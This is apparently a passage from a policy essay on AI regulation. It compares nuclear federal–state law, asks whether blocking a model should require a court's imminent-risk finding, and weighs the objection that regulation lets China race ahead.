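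Nuclear law divides power between the federal government and the states. Only the federal government may regulate radiation safety at a nuclear plant, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that halted new plants for economic reasons until there was a way to dispose of their waste. The following year it let a jury award punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company. An AI law could similarly reserve the decision to block a model for a federal regulator while states kept their own rules on disclosure, children's safety and compensation. Requiring every state's approval for a release would be hard to defend, since one cautious state could hold up a product for all the others. Letting states demand incident reports would do much less harm, and it would be useful if a president told the federal regulator to stop investigating.

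### Whether blocking a model needs a judge

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and concludes that business interests won out over safety. The government can now send an export letter without going to a judge, as he says, but no court has ruled that such a letter is lawful, so the government may not have the power he compares the draft with.

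Anthropic, which has already had to sue the Pentagon, also has legitimate reasons to want the government to have to justify its actions toward the company to a judge. The public shares that interest, because officials who must persuade a court have to put evidence on the record.

Going to court first need not be slow, because a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. The harder part for the government is proving that the danger is "imminent". That standard fits a model that is already attacking something much better than one that will probably help someone build a weapon within a year, which is what many safety researchers worry about. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has the same limit, although it lets the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards.

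In a real emergency, it seems better for the regulator to act before going to court, provided that the order expires quickly unless a judge extends it. For a decision that can wait, such as whether a new model meets a published standard, the regulator can decide and the company can appeal, as nuclear operators do. Requiring a court order for every block would leave the hardest technical judgements to judges, who have no staff to check them. In 1979, Judge Warren had to choose between physicists who disagreed, and he deferred to the government.

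### Slowing down while others go on

The race objection is that a domestic law binds only domestic companies. If American developers wait for approval and Chinese ones don't, the most capable models will eventually come from China, built under rules Americans can't influence. CSIS describes the federal government as worried that overregulation would discourage AI development. According to Hashim and colleagues, Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, also wants safeguards that still let America move fast.

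How much a law slows a country down depends on which decision it regulates. A 30-day review before release delays sales by 30 days, but the company's researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. A review before internal use slows the company more, because companies now rely on their newest models for research. If staff had to wait 30 days to use each of four successive models, and research stopped completely during each wait, the company would lose about four months. That could matter, because the best Chinese models are only some months behind. The objection that regulation slows the country down therefore applies more strongly to the SAFE AI Act than to the MONITOR Act, even though only the MONITOR Act requires a licence.

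Since August 2023, China has also generally required firms that offer chatbots to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register with the government before launch. This is very different from a safety licence, because much of the review concerns political content and it does not cover research or services sold only abroad. But Chinese companies narrowed the gap with US companies while complying with it, which undermines the claim that requiring approval before release destroys a competitive AI industry.

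American companies have to meet the European law's requirements to sell in Europe, whatever Congress does. They would therefore still have to write safety assessments even if every American rule were repealed. Repeal would only mean that a foreign government received the assessments and the US government did not.

The objection is strongest against a pause, because a country that stops training gives up its lead for as long as others continue. To avoid that, Ansari's proposal and the Ban Superintelligence Act would need an agreement with China, but the US and China have so far discussed little more than guardrails and a channel for incidents. The objection is weakest against requirements to disclose information, report incidents and be able to shut down a model. These take a few weeks of staff time, and a country does not benefit from a lead in models that its companies cannot shut down.
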